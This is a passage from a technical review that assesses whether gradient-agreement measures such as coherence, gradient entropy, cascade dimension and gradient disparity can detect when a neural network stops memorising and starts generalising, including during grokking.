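None of this theory provides a threshold at which a network has stopped memorising. In the "real" linear dataset, all four training errors shrink together, so α stays at 5/8 throughout training, while the loss on the held-out example falls from 0.5 to 0.02. High coherence helped to produce this generalisation, but a researcher could not have detected the improvement by tracking α.

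The one-step ratio R also describes the next step, not the network's current state. A network with a large gap between training and test loss could still take a next step that reduces both. Recovering the gap from R would require knowing R and the size of the loss reduction at every earlier step.

Grokking creates a more basic problem. Liu and colleagues' formula can never give an R above 1, because the expected training improvement equals the expected test improvement plus a term that cannot be negative. In Power and colleagues' division run, the loss on unseen entries fell late, long after training accuracy had become close to perfect. Little training loss was left by then, so the test loss must have fallen by more than the training loss, and the true ratio must have been above 1. The formula therefore fails in the part of the run where a diagnostic would be most useful.

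Chatterjee and Zielinski also expect that, with a small enough learning rate, the generalisation gap cannot decrease as training continues. They write that a violation would reveal an interesting limitation of the theory. Grokking looks like such a violation, and *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it can occur even in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

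The prediction doesn't strictly follow from their theorem, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap, and the gap can shrink while that limit rises. Weight decay, which the theorem leaves out, also brings two training runs closer together by shrinking the difference between their weights at every step. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' division run didn't use it, though the learning rate in that run may not have been small enough for the prediction to apply.

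### When training gradients approach zero

Once every training gradient is exactly zero, coherence, signal-to-noise ratio and cosine stiffness all become zero divided by zero. Chatterjee and Zielinski set α to 0 in this case. In the linear example, this convention makes α drop from 5/8 to 0 when the fit becomes perfect, although the network's generalisation has not changed.

Before that point, the result depends on which gradients vanish first. If all of them shrink by the same factor, the ratios stay the same. If some reach zero while the others stay unchanged, α falls in proportion to the share that are still nonzero. For example, if 990 of 1,000 examples have zero gradients and the other ten agree perfectly, α is 0.01. This is true whether the network fitted the 990 by learning a rule or by memorising them, so a late fall in coherence is weak evidence of memorisation.

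Weight decay can also change what a network does without changing the agreement between its gradients. For example, suppose a model multiplies two input numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. The correct rule is ordinary addition, so both weights should be 1. The training examples are 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, and the weights start at 6 and −4. The model gets both examples right, but its answer to 1 + 0 is 6.

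For both training examples, the gradient changes w₁ and w₂ by equal amounts, so only weight decay can reduce the difference between them. If weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step, the difference halves about every 700 steps, and the model's answer to 1 + 0 moves towards 1. Meanwhile, small training gradients keep the sum of the weights near 2. The cosine between these gradients stays at 1 and their α stays at 0.74, so the model generalises late without any change in either measure.

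Like changing the answers to held-out addition pairs, changing the correct rule to 3x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, would leave the training run identical, because that rule also fits both training examples. Under that rule, the model's weights would approach their correct values, 3 and −1, and then move past them.

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) reaches a similar result in a more general setting. Late in training, the test loss can change slowly while the training loss has no slow component. Whether the network ends up near the best test loss depends on a separate assumption about the data, which optimisation alone does not guarantee.

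### Newer theory

*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) calls research on the gradient signal-to-noise ratio "relatively underexplored", but work on related theory has continued.

*Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) addresses Liu and colleagues' weakest assumption, that training and test gradients stay alike. It bounds the difference between the average gradient over the training set and the average over the data distribution. The bound has a stability term for how much the gradient changes when one training example changes, a term for gradient variance divided by the number of examples, and a smaller correction. The stability term covers the dependence on the training set that Liu and colleagues left out, and the variance term resembles the noise in their formula. Measuring that dependence directly would mean retraining with examples replaced. A small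 gradient difference also doesn't imply a small loss difference, since test loss can be high and nearly flat.

Chatterjee and Zielinski list computing a useful generalisation bound from the training set alone as an open problem. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) derives a stability-based bound from the training path and reports that it correlates tightly with the true generalisation gap. The bound could therefore help rank networks, but the correlation doesn't provide a cut-off between memorising and generalising.

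*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim. Litman and Guo treat each example in a batch as a one-example test set for a training step on the others. The average improvement on these held-out examples is proportional to the average of g₁·g₂ over all pairs of different examples, which is stiffness without the normalisation. For a batch of new examples, they prove that this average is an unbiased estimate of how fast the test loss would fall in a small step.

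Their result leads to a rule that updates a parameter only if its squared mean gradient exceeds the gradient's variance divided by b − 1, where b is the number of examples in the batch. For a batch of 101, the signal-to-noise ratio (squared mean divided by variance) must be above 0.01. The rule is for deciding whether a single parameter's next update should help on new data, and many parameters can pass or fail it at any stage of training.

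Litman and Guo also propose an explanation of grokking. They divide the training error into a part that training has acted on and a "reservoir" that it hasn't, and prove that the reservoir cannot affect test predictions. In their view, grokking happens when useful signal moves out of the reservoir as the network's sensitivities change. This explanation seems harder to apply to a network that already fits its training examples almost perfectly, because little error is left in the reservoir. For squared loss, they prove that changes in the training outputs exactly determine changes in the test outputs, but the proof only covers training on the loss alone, without weight decay. In the addition example, weight decay changes the network's answer to 1 + 0 from 6 to about 1, while its answers to the training examples barely change.

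The estimate is also unbiased only if the batch is independent of everything the network has learned so far. Litman and Guo acknowledge that repeated passes through the data break this assumption. Manir and Rupa's network, for example, trained on the same 1,882 addition pairs for tens of thousands of steps. When every batch is new, the assumption holds, but the diagnostic is much less necessary because the loss on each batch before the update is already an unbiased estimate of test loss.

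## Gradient measurements recorded during training runs

Researchers have no theoretical value of a gradient measure that marks the end of memorisation, so they have mostly looked for one in training runs. They compute the measure at intervals, plot it beside training and test accuracy, and look for changes that happen at the same time. Most of these studies have no comparison runs in which the network fit its training data but never generalised, so a match is usually only weak evidence that the measure tracks the change from memorisation to generalisation.

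### Absolute gradient entropy on addition modulo 97

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralGrok*, recorded absolute gradient entropy (AGE), the sum of −|g| ln |g| over a gradient's entries, for a two-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. They used half of the 9,409 sums for training and the other half for testing. They compared three training methods:

- Standard training used a small amount of weight decay.
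- GrokFast-MA, an earlier method for speeding up grokking, strengthened the slowly changing part of the gradient by averaging over recent steps.
- NeuralGrok used a small second network to reweight the gradient's entries, then rescaled the result to length 1.

Standard training took 1,650 steps to reach 95% test accuracy, GrokFast-MA took 1,780 and NeuralGrok took 900. With all three methods, AGE rose while training accuracy climbed from zero to nearly perfect, and fell while test accuracy climbed. Zhou and colleagues think the network first fits the training sums in a complicated way and then compresses what it memorised into a pattern that generalises. They call AGE "an effective indicator of phase transitions".

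The curves fit that description, but Zhou and colleagues used the accuracy curves to mark the memorisation and generalisation windows. They give no threshold for identifying the start of each window from the AGE curve alone. They also report no lead time, no AGE curve for a network that fitted the training sums without generalising, and no comparison with the length of the gradient.

The missing comparison with gradient length matters most, because AGE usually rises and falls with that length. Early in training, the gradient can grow even as the network's errors shrink, because the output's sensitivity to the parameters can increase faster than the errors decrease. Later, the errors become so small that the gradient shrinks too. This would be enough to produce the reported rise in AGE during fitting and its later fall, with no change in the gradient's spread. A network that memorised random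 answers could well show the same curve.

Zhou and colleagues also plotted AGE for the NeuralGrok run before and after the second network transformed the gradients. AGE spiked around step 500 in the original gradients but changed smoothly in the transformed ones. Both curves come from the same network at the same steps, so the network's complexity can't explain the difference between them.

Some of Zhou and colleagues' other runs could have provided a harder test. After generalising, networks with standard training swung between nearly 100% and less than 5% test accuracy. If AGE tracks generalisation, it should rise with each collapse. They don't analyse this, and training accuracy seems to have been unstable too. If so, the problem would have been visible from the training data alone. Their failed runs are less useful because standard training didn't fit the training set with ten times the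 weight decay, or on a harder task with five input numbers.

### The precedent in weight entropy

Golechha had already presented similar evidence for absolute weight entropy (AWE), which applies the same formula to weights. In the main experiment, Golechha trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and measured its accuracy on 1,000 test images. AWE stayed level while the network overfitted, then fell sharply as test accuracy rose. Golechha describes the loss as cross-entropy in the main text but lists squared error in the table of settings.

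*Omnigrok* had attributed grokking to the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) falling into a suitable range. Golechha disputed this and tested it by subtracting 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the sum of squared weights from the loss, so that training favoured larger weights. The network still generalised late while its weight norm rose into the hundreds, and AWE fell again.

This run is good evidence that grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm, but weaker evidence that AWE measures something beyond the size of the weights. AWE seems to start near 12,000 in both runs. If the plots show the network's 200 × 200 layer, that is close to the maximum for uniformly distributed weights, about 12,130. From that maximum, doubling every weight lowers AWE to about 7,450, and halving every weight lowers it to about 10,270. AWE could therefore fall in both runs just because the weights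 grew in one and shrank in the other.

Golechha also trained an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, on film reviews from the IMDb dataset. AWE again fell with generalisation, but so did the weight norm, so this run doesn't separate AWE's link to generalisation from the weight norm's. Golechha concludes that AWE and two other measures can help to "study and predict generalization", but doesn't test a forecast. The only early change Golechha describes is that one of the other measures, the share of neurons with outputs near zero, levelled off just before test accuracy rose.

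### Drift, diffusion and the dispute over compression

An older series of studies compares gradients across batches. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. For each layer, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the gradient across batches and compared their norms. The ratio of the two norms is a signal-to-noise ratio for the whole layer.

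At first the mean of the gradients across batches was much larger than their standard deviation, so different batches moved the weights in largely the same direction. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby call this the drift phase. At about epoch 350 the network entered a diffusion phase, in which the standard deviation was much larger than the mean and the weights moved almost at random.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby linked the shift from the drift phase to the diffusion phase to changes in the information in each layer. They used mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. During the drift phase, the layers gained information about the correct class, and during the diffusion phase they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby call these processes fitting and compression. They argue that random movement of the weights causes compression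 by removing details of the input that the network doesn't need, and that compression is largely why deep networks avoid overfitting.

These phases don't correspond to memorising and then generalising, because the networks were already learning to generalise during the drift phase, before the gradients shifted. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby calculated the information about the correct class over all 4,096 patterns, so it reflects performance on new examples as well as training ones, and it rose during the drift phase. Whether generalisation then improved or worsened depended on the amount of training data. With 85% of the patterns used for training, the information about the class mostly continued to rise during compression. With only 5%, both phases appeared again, but this information fell substantially in the second phase, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby say looks very much like overfitting.

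When the training loss is near a minimum, any remaining gradients nearly cancel out, so their mean is small compared with their standard deviation. This is also a reason to expect the gradients to shift, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge that such a shift "is expected in general" once the training error levels off.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the original result with the original tanh neurons, whose output flattens out at −1 and 1. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the layers never compressed their inputs.

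"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" explains why tanh and ReLU networks give different results using a single neuron that multiplies a random input by a weight w and applies tanh. Mutual information is calculated by sorting the outputs into 30 bins between −1 and 1, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did. When w is moderate, the outputs occupy many bins and carry a lot of information about the input. When w is very large, nearly all of them fall into the two end bins and carry only about one bit, roughly the input's sign. The measured information therefore falls as the weights grow. With ReLU, the information keeps rising because the output has no upper limit.

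Saxe and colleagues also tested whether random movement causes compression. When they trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of choosing batches, the tanh networks compressed just as before. In another experiment, tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and overfitted at the same time.

Their most important result for diagnostics is that the gradient signal-to-noise ratio shifted from high to low in every case they examined, including linear networks and MNIST networks that did not compress. They conclude that the shift is general but "not causally related to compression".

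Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby disputed the result for ReLU networks, arguing that weak estimates of mutual information had hidden the compression. Better estimates could change the conclusion about ReLU, because the measured information in a noiseless network depends heavily on the choice of bins, but they would barely affect the gradient result. Both groups found the shift in the gradients, and the original explanation for it, that the training error has levelled off, applies whether or not a network compresses. A drop in the signal-to-noise ratio is therefore good evidence that fast fitting has ended, which the training loss already shows. It doesn't show whether the network has memorised its examples.

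### A third phase in physics-informed networks

In some longer runs, the gradients later come back into agreement. In *Learning in PINNs*, Anagnostopoulos, Toscano and colleagues (2024) studied physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve equations such as those for fluid flow. The training examples are points in space and time, and the loss measures how badly the network's output violates the equation at those points. The test error is the distance between the network's output and the exact solution.

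At each step, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues split the training points into batches, calculated a gradient for every batch without updating the network, and divided the length of the mean gradient by the length of the standard deviation. They then made one update using all the points. The ratio first fell quickly while the test error hardly moved, then stayed low and noisy while the error began to fall. After more than 10,000 steps it jumped and stabilised, and the test error fell fastest. They call this third phase "diffusion equilibrium". They point out that similar jumps appear in earlier studies, which didn't discuss them, probably because those runs were shorter.

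Like coherence, this ratio depends on batch size. For batches of m independent points, dividing it by √m gives the ratio for individual points. With 100 points per batch, for example, a ratio of 10 becomes 1. After this correction, the ratio was slightly below 1 during the third phase in all four main problems. Its square equals α/(1 − α), where α is coherence, so coherence was slightly below 0.5. That is far higher than the maximum of about 0.0008 in Chatterjee and Zielinski's ImageNet experiment.

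Here a sharp change in gradient agreement coincided with better results on the test measure, in several different problems. That is stronger evidence of tracking than the drift-to-diffusion shift provides. Turning it into a detector would be difficult, though, for reasons that Anagnostopoulos and colleagues mostly report themselves:

- The timing and height of the jump varied between problems. For the Burgers equation, a simpler problem with a sharp discontinuity, the third phase began after only about 500 steps, and the uncorrected ratio never rose above 1.
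- In a model of fluid flow in a mouse brain, the ratio jumped several times before the main transition. Each jump came with a partial fall in test error, but the network remained stuck in a poor solution.
- In a simulation of flow in a closed cavity, an ordinary network reached the third phase but its test error stayed at around 60%. A version that gave extra weight to the worst-fitting points reached about 6%.

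The cavity result shows that gradient agreement alone can't certify a good solution. In the ordinary cavity network, large errors persisted in part of the region, and the gradients from those points had either vanished or cancelled out. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues likewise conclude that agreement isn't enough, and that the remaining errors must also be spread evenly over the training points.

This third phase is also unlikely to be a switch from memorisation to generalisation. A grokking network has already fitted its training examples before it generalises, but these networks still violated the equation at many training points when the third phase began, so the late improvement looks more like training finally succeeding. The jump might still help in deciding whether to continue a long run, but a run that has already fitted its training points would be a better test of generalisation.

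### Simulated cascades on XOR

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, uses a more elaborate measure, borrowed from a model of earthquakes. In that model, stress builds up at one point, passes to neighbouring points when it exceeds a limit, and may set off a cascade. Wang treats the entries of a gradient as the stress:

1. Assign each parameter to a point in a randomly generated web of links. The web has nothing to do with the architecture of the neural network.
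2. Set the limit so that 10% of the gradient entries exceed it in absolute value.
3. Let each point above the limit give away 30% of its value, divided equally among its neighbours. This can push a neighbour above the limit, or below it if the two values have opposite signs.
4. Repeat until no point exceeds the limit, or for at most 20 rounds. The size of the cascade is the number of active points, added up over all rounds.

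Wang then repeats this for networks of different sizes and fits the relationship

largest cascade ∝ Nᴰ

where N is the number of parameters. If D is 1, a network with ten times as many parameters has a cascade ten times as large. If D is 0.9 the cascade is about 8 times as large, and if D is 1.2 it is about 16 times as large.

Unlike AGE, D doesn't change when every gradient entry shrinks by the same factor, because the limit shrinks too. But the procedure makes a value near 1 likely. 10% of the points always start above the limit, so the first round adds N/10 to the cascade whatever the gradient looks like. D can differ from 1 only if the later rounds behave differently in large and small networks. Consistent with this, Wang measured a D of 0.99 for random gradients.

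The first experiment used XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. Wang trained networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, with six random starts each. Accuracy jumped between epochs 12 and 134, depending on the network's size. D was 0.90 before the jump and 1.20 after it, each with an uncertainty of about 0.02. The largest network's cascade size per parameter was therefore about 0.7 times the smallest network's before the jump and about 1.9 times after it.

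The change in D is clear, but XOR has only four possible inputs, and Wang used all four for both training and evaluation. Training and evaluation accuracy jumped together, so there was no period in which a network had memorised the training examples without generalising. Without held-out examples, the experiment can show only that D changed when the network learned the four answers.

D is also hard to use as a diagnostic. It is a slope fitted across networks of several sizes, so it can't be calculated from a single training run. The "before" and "after" values also come from splitting each run at its transition, which Wang located using accuracy. This is a reasonable way to compare the two periods, but it can't be done until the transition has happened. Wang also recorded gradients only every ten epochs, so a network that learned at epoch 12 can have contributed at most two snapshots to the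 "before" value.

Wang calls the lack of a test set "a methodological feature, not a limitation", because it isolates the change in the gradients from differences between training and test behaviour. That defence is fair if the claim is only about abrupt learning. Wang relies on a companion study for claims about generalisation.

### The companion study on modular addition

In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) trained transformers on 80% of the 3,481 sums in addition modulo 59 and tested them on the rest. The main analysis covers six model sizes, from 6,635 to 115,003 parameters. Wang dates generalisation to the first recorded epoch with test accuracy above 99%.

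On modular addition, D fell from 1.12 before generalisation to 0.92 after it, the opposite direction to its change on XOR. A second modulus, 47, gave a similar fall, which supports this result. The XOR paper says that the companion study confirms "the identical D(t) signature", which can only mean that D crosses 1 in both tasks. Wang suggests that whether D starts above or below 1 depends on the task and architecture, and that D = 1 attracts networks as they generalise. The XOR values don't fit well with attraction, since D started 0.10 away from 1 and ended 0.20 away. Wang also describes D = 1 as a boundary between two regimes, which fits better, but two tasks are too few to establish that a crossing marks generalisation across tasks.

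In the companion study, Wang also tested whether the measurement itself creates the effect. In the XOR experiment, the cascade rotated the training gradients by about 30 degrees. Wang therefore repeated the analysis with ordinary training, running the cascade only on copies of the gradients. Around the transition, D differed between the two versions by at most 0.11 on XOR and 0.14 on modular addition. Wang considers these differences small. They are small compared with the full change in D on XOR, but larger than the 0.08 gap between 1 and the final value of D on modular addition. The exact time at which D crosses 1 is therefore less certain than the overall change.

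Unlike the XOR experiment, this study includes networks that never generalised, and their D stayed above 1. At epoch 100, D was about 1.75 for these networks and about 1.02 for those that later counted as successes. Wang says D separates the two groups 100 to 200 epochs before generalisation and could serve as an early warning.

This is the most useful comparison in either paper, but it doesn't yet provide an early warning. To calculate the two values, Wang first had to sort the runs by whether they would generalise, which is what a forecast would need to predict. The successful group also had only the six standard model sizes, while the other included failed runs of every available size, and a slope fitted across sizes can change with the sizes included. Wang gives a range of 29 to 3,000 epochs for the transition across model sizes, so some of the "later successful" networks had probably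 already generalised by epoch 100.

D's clear fall through 1 also depends on lining up the runs by the epoch at which each generalised. Plotted against ordinary training time, D for the successful networks goes up and down with "no evident D=1 crossing". Wang plausibly attributes this to mixing networks at different stages, but ordinary training time is the only measure available while a run is still going.

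### Cascades in language models

Wang and Du (2026), in *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied the cascade to two families of language models. For four Pico-LM models, they used gradients saved at 125 points in training, but only for some of each model's layers. For five Pythia models, only the weights were available, so they used the change in the weights between saved checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart. These changes also depend on the optimiser, so they are an imperfect substitute for gradients.

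After early training, D averaged 0.988 for Pico-LM and 0.996 for Pythia, and neither family had a sharp crossing like the one Wang reported for grokking. D also did not correlate significantly with how strongly performance depended on model size (correlations of −0.10 for Pico-LM and −0.11 for Pythia).

D's usefulness on small arithmetic tasks hasn't carried over to language models. This isn't a failed prediction of grokking, because these models went through no sudden change in performance for D to mark. Wang and Du accept that D no longer marks a transition there and turn to other features of the cascade. In Pico-LM, for example, models predicted text better as the average share of active points per round fell. Wang and Du warn that neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the usual significance tests don't apply. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated,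 so this correlation would need testing on runs where performance stalls or gets worse.

Wang and Du also compared the real gradients with random numbers and with shuffled copies of the same gradients. They suggest that D stays near 1 for Pythia because structure in the sizes of the gradient entries and structure in their arrangement partly cancel out. They treat this explanation as qualitative because D differs only slightly between real gradients and random numbers. The procedure therefore gives a D close to 1 both for the steadily improving language models they studied and for random noise.

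## Experiments with random labels and single examples

A network trained on random labels can fit its training set only by memorising it, so a measure that detects memorisation should behave differently on random labels than on true ones. Most of the recorded training runs did not include this comparison.

A network trained on random labels can still learn something general. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, networks that had first trained on randomly labelled images learned a second set of images faster than networks starting from scratch, even after a correction for the size of the weights. The first round of training must have taught them something about images, which could also make gradients from different examples agree. Replacing the images with random noise removes this possibility, because noise has no common visual structure to learn.

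Both kinds of test compare one network with another, but a phase detector has to work within a single run. A measure that fails to separate true data from random data is unlikely to be a good detector, but one that succeeds still needs to be tested within a run.

### Coherence on real images and on noise

Chatterjee and Zielinski ran their main test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained one ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on the photographs and another on pure noise in place of the photographs, both without weight decay. At intervals they measured mα, which is approximately the number of examples in a sample of 50,000 that a step on one example helps.

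On real photographs, mα started near 1, peaked at about 40 within the first few epochs, and stayed around 20 while most of the learning took place. On noise it usually stayed below 5. Both networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy, but only the one trained on photographs did well on test images. Chatterjee and Zielinski repeated the comparison with random labels on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and ImageNet, and reported similar differences.

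This is good evidence that agreement between gradients is related to what a network can learn from its data. It is much weaker evidence that coherence can detect training phases, because mα returned to about 1 at the end of both runs, when one network had generalised and the other had memorised noise. Measuring coherence only at the end would not have distinguished the two networks.

Chatterjee and Zielinski found the same rise and fall in coherence on real and random data across several networks, and they attribute it to optimisation, not generalisation. In one of their examples, coherence rises and falls without any change from memorising to generalising. The model multiplies its input by a single weight w, and the two training examples are an input of 2 with a target of 3 and an input of 1 with a target of 9. No weight fits both. If training starts at w = −5, the examples push the weight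 up with strengths of 26 and 14, and the coherence α is 0.92. At w = −1, both push up with a strength of 10, so α is 1. At w = 3, they push equally hard in opposite directions, so α is 0 and training stops.

The first few training steps are misleading too. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet, an older and simpler image network, on noise, the correction for each example at first also improved the network's answers to thousands of others. The initial weights were so poor that nearly all the examples needed the same correction.

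### High coherence during memorisation

AlexNet also produced the clearest exception later in training. On noise, its mα reached 40, the same as the peak for ResNet-50 on real photographs. AlexNet's own peak on real photographs was more than twice as high and came much earlier, so comparing the two AlexNet runs still gives the right order. But a fixed cut-off of, say, 20 would classify the memorising AlexNet as generalising.

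Chatterjee and Zielinski traced the high value to particular layers. In the first layer, mα was about 1 on noise, so each example pushed the weights in its own direction. In the last few layers, the examples' gradients were about as aligned on noise as on photographs. Averaging over the whole network hid the low value in the first layer, where much of the memorising seemed to take place.

Gradients in the later layers can agree even when a model stores its training examples one by one. Suppose a small model is trained on four examples that have nothing in common. The first layer has a separate weight for each example, and the second layer multiplies the result by one shared weight. Each first-layer weight helps only one example, so mα is 1 in that layer. Increasing the shared weight moves all four outputs towards their targets, so the second layer's gradients agree perfectly and mα is 4,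 the highest possible value.

Measuring each layer separately would help, but a researcher would have to know which layer to watch. The first layer is a natural place to memorise noise here, because the inputs are random. With real photographs and random labels, memorisation could well happen in other layers.

Chatterjee and Zielinski reported even higher values in an earlier preprint, *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All* (2020). With completely random labels on ImageNet, mα reached the hundreds, which they called their most surprising result. They took this to mean that networks find common patterns even where generalisation is impossible. Their 2022 paper gives a reason to distrust the size of these values. Many image networks contain layers that rescale each example using the statistics of its batch, so an example has no gradient of its own. The preprint used running averages of those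 statistics instead. When the loss changed quickly, the averages lagged behind and greatly inflated coherence.

That correction doesn't explain the AlexNet result, because AlexNet has no such layers. Shared visual structure can't explain it either, because the images were noise. So coherence can rise while a network memorises. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes a passage from the preprint in which Chatterjee and Zielinski write that their data connect gradient alignment to generalisation but that "this connection is complicated".

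### Larger initial weights

Random-label experiments change the training data, but Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, kept the data and true labels the same and changed only the network's initial weights. They trained a two-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and drew the first layer's initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each neuron in the first layer applied a sine function to its input.

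With small σ, the network generalised. As σ increased, it still fitted every training image, but its test accuracy fell until it was no better than guessing. Mehta and colleagues call this extreme memorisation and also found it on two other image datasets.

The mathematics behind the sine network is fairly simple. For two inputs x and x′, the similarity between the first layer's outputs at the start of training is roughly proportional to

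exp(−σ²|x − x′|²/2)

If the inputs are a distance of 1 apart, this factor is 0.61 when σ is 1, 0.011 when σ is 3 and about 0.000004 when σ is 5. With large initial weights, even similar images therefore produce nearly unrelated outputs from the first layer. The gradient for the second layer is the error multiplied by these outputs, so the gradients of different images are nearly at right angles. A step that improves the network's answer for one image barely changes its answer for any other, including the test images.

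Mehta and colleagues measured this with an alignment score:

Ω = average of gᵢ·gⱼ over pairs of different examples / (average gradient length)²

They calculated Ω separately for the images in each category and averaged the results. Unlike cosine stiffness, Ω gives more weight to larger gradients. In the earlier example, with nine tiny gradients in one direction and a large one at right angles to them, cosine stiffness is 0.8 but Ω is 0.007.

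In-class alignment fell along with test accuracy as σ increased, and both fell less with ReLU neurons. Every network was trained on true labels and reached perfect training accuracy, so neither the labels nor the training fit can explain the difference in alignment.

The same experiments suggest that coherence measured over the whole training set is a poor predictor of generalisation. Mehta and colleagues also tested gradient diversity, the sum of the squared gradient lengths divided by the squared length of the summed gradients, and found that it did not correlate with generalisation. Gradient diversity is exactly 1/(mα). A measure and its reciprocal can correlate differently with a third quantity, but they rank networks in opposite orders, so mα probably would not have done much better. Separating the images by category therefore seems to matter.

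The timing of low alignment is a bigger limitation for detecting phases. With large σ, the second layer's gradients are nearly unrelated before training begins, when the network has not memorised anything. Low alignment at that point reflects a starting point from which the network is likely to memorise. Mehta and colleagues compared trained networks with different starting points and used no weight decay, so they had little reason to expect late generalisation. Their result doesn't show whether alignment would recover if one of these networks later grokked.

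### Gradient disparity as a signal to stop

A measure that separates good networks from bad ones may still be useful for deciding when to stop training. Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, propose gradient disparity for this purpose. For two batches with gradients g₁ and g₂, it is the distance between them:

D = |g₁ − g₂|

The idea is to compare a step on one batch with a step on another. Suppose g₁ and g₂ are the gradients from the stiffness example, (3, 0) and (1, 2), and the learning rate is again 0.01. A step on batch 1 lowers the loss by about 0.09 on batch 1 and 0.03 on batch 2. A step on batch 2 lowers it by about 0.03 on batch 1 and 0.05 on batch 2. Each batch's loss therefore falls less when the step is taken on the other batch, by 0.06 for batch 1 and 0.02 for batch 2. These differences add up to 0.08, which is the learning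 rate times D². If they stay high throughout training, the network mostly learns things at each step that apply to one batch only.

Forouzesh and Thiran also prove an upper bound on the penalties in terms of classification error, without assuming that the steps are small enough for this approximation. The bound rises with D but is loose. With their usual batch size of 128 and a 95% confidence level, it limits the sum of the two penalties only to about 0.74, even when the gradients are identical and the true penalties are zero. The evidence for using disparity is therefore mainly experimental.

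Disparity is an imperfect measure of agreement. Adding the same large vector to both gradients makes them agree more closely but leaves D unchanged, and halving both gradients halves D. To limit the effect of gradient scale, Forouzesh and Thiran divide the losses in each batch by their standard deviation before computing the gradients. They then average D over all ten pairs from five batches, and stop training once this average has risen in five epochs, not necessarily in a row.

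They compare this rule mostly with k-fold cross-validation, which uses validation data more thoroughly than a single held-out set does. It splits the data into k parts and trains k networks, leaving out a different part each time for validation. With 256 images of handwritten digits, stopping by disparity gave a test accuracy of 79%, compared with 63% for five-fold cross-validation. With 1,280 images from CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 37% and 36%, respectively.

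Much of this advantage probably comes from having more data. Each network in five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the images, while disparity lets a network train on all of them. Forouzesh and Thiran conclude that when the labels are clean, both methods find the right time to stop, and that the extra data accounts for the better result.

A fairer comparison uses cross-validation only to choose the stopping epoch and then retrains on all the data. Forouzesh and Thiran did this for four cases in which they had randomised half the labels. The test losses were as follows (lower is better):

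| Data and network | Disparity | Ten-fold cross-validation | Cross-validation, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 4.46 | 5.02 | 4.96 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 4.59 | 4.06 | 4.13 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 2.52 | 2.13 | 2.20 |
| Handwritten digits, AlexNet | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Disparity gave a clearly lower loss in one of the four cases and a clearly higher loss in two. It gave the highest accuracy in all four, although for the digits it reached 97.32% and retraining reached 97.31%. In the case where it did better on both measures, accuracy was below 4% because the network had only 1,280 images from 100 categories to learn from. Disparity is therefore a reasonable substitute for cross-validation when labels are noisy, but the evidence that it is better is mixed.

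The result also depends on how long the researcher waits before stopping training. Forouzesh and Thiran state that disparity gives similar or higher accuracy at all 20 stopping thresholds they tried, but for the 256 digit images they report 30% for disparity and 41% for cross-validation when training stops at the first rise. With noisy digit labels, waiting for 25 rises gives 92.6% for disparity and 94.7% for cross-validation. Disparity is more accurate in both cases when each method uses its best threshold, but a researcher without test data would not know which threshold that was.

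Disparity requires many fewer gradient calculations than five-fold cross-validation, about 105 per epoch compared with about 400 when each epoch has 100 batches. Its main benefit over a single held-out set is that no images have to be set aside. Forouzesh and Thiran accept that validation loss is practical and reliable when clean data are plentiful.

They also say that disparity becomes uninformative when the gradients are very small, and that values from different batch sizes are hard to compare. In their experiments, disparity usually rose with batch size, but began to fall at 512 images for CIFAR-10 and 256 for CIFAR-100.

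Random labels raised disparity even early in training, when the gap between training and test error was still close to zero at every noise level. Disparity is therefore a promising way to compare the quality of two datasets on the same network. No single disparity value separates memorising from generalising, because disparity also changes with the network, the batch size and the amount of data.

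This rule, like the one Mahsereci and colleagues proposed, could stop a grokking run too early. Forouzesh and Thiran leave to future work a related case in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. They expect tiny gradients to cause little trouble in practice because overfitting usually begins well before the training loss is close to zero, but grokking happens after the loss has reached that level.

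### Memorisation one example at a time

So far, memorisation has been a property of a whole network. Feldman and Zhang turned Feldman's definition for individual examples into a score in 2020. For training example i, it is

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

The probabilities are over random choices in training, such as the initial weights. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary photograph of a dog has a score of 0.01, because networks classify it correctly 100% of the time when it is in the training set and 99% of the time when it isn't. If the same photograph were labelled "lorry", networks might give that label 98% of the time after training on it and 1% of the time otherwise, for a score of 0.97.

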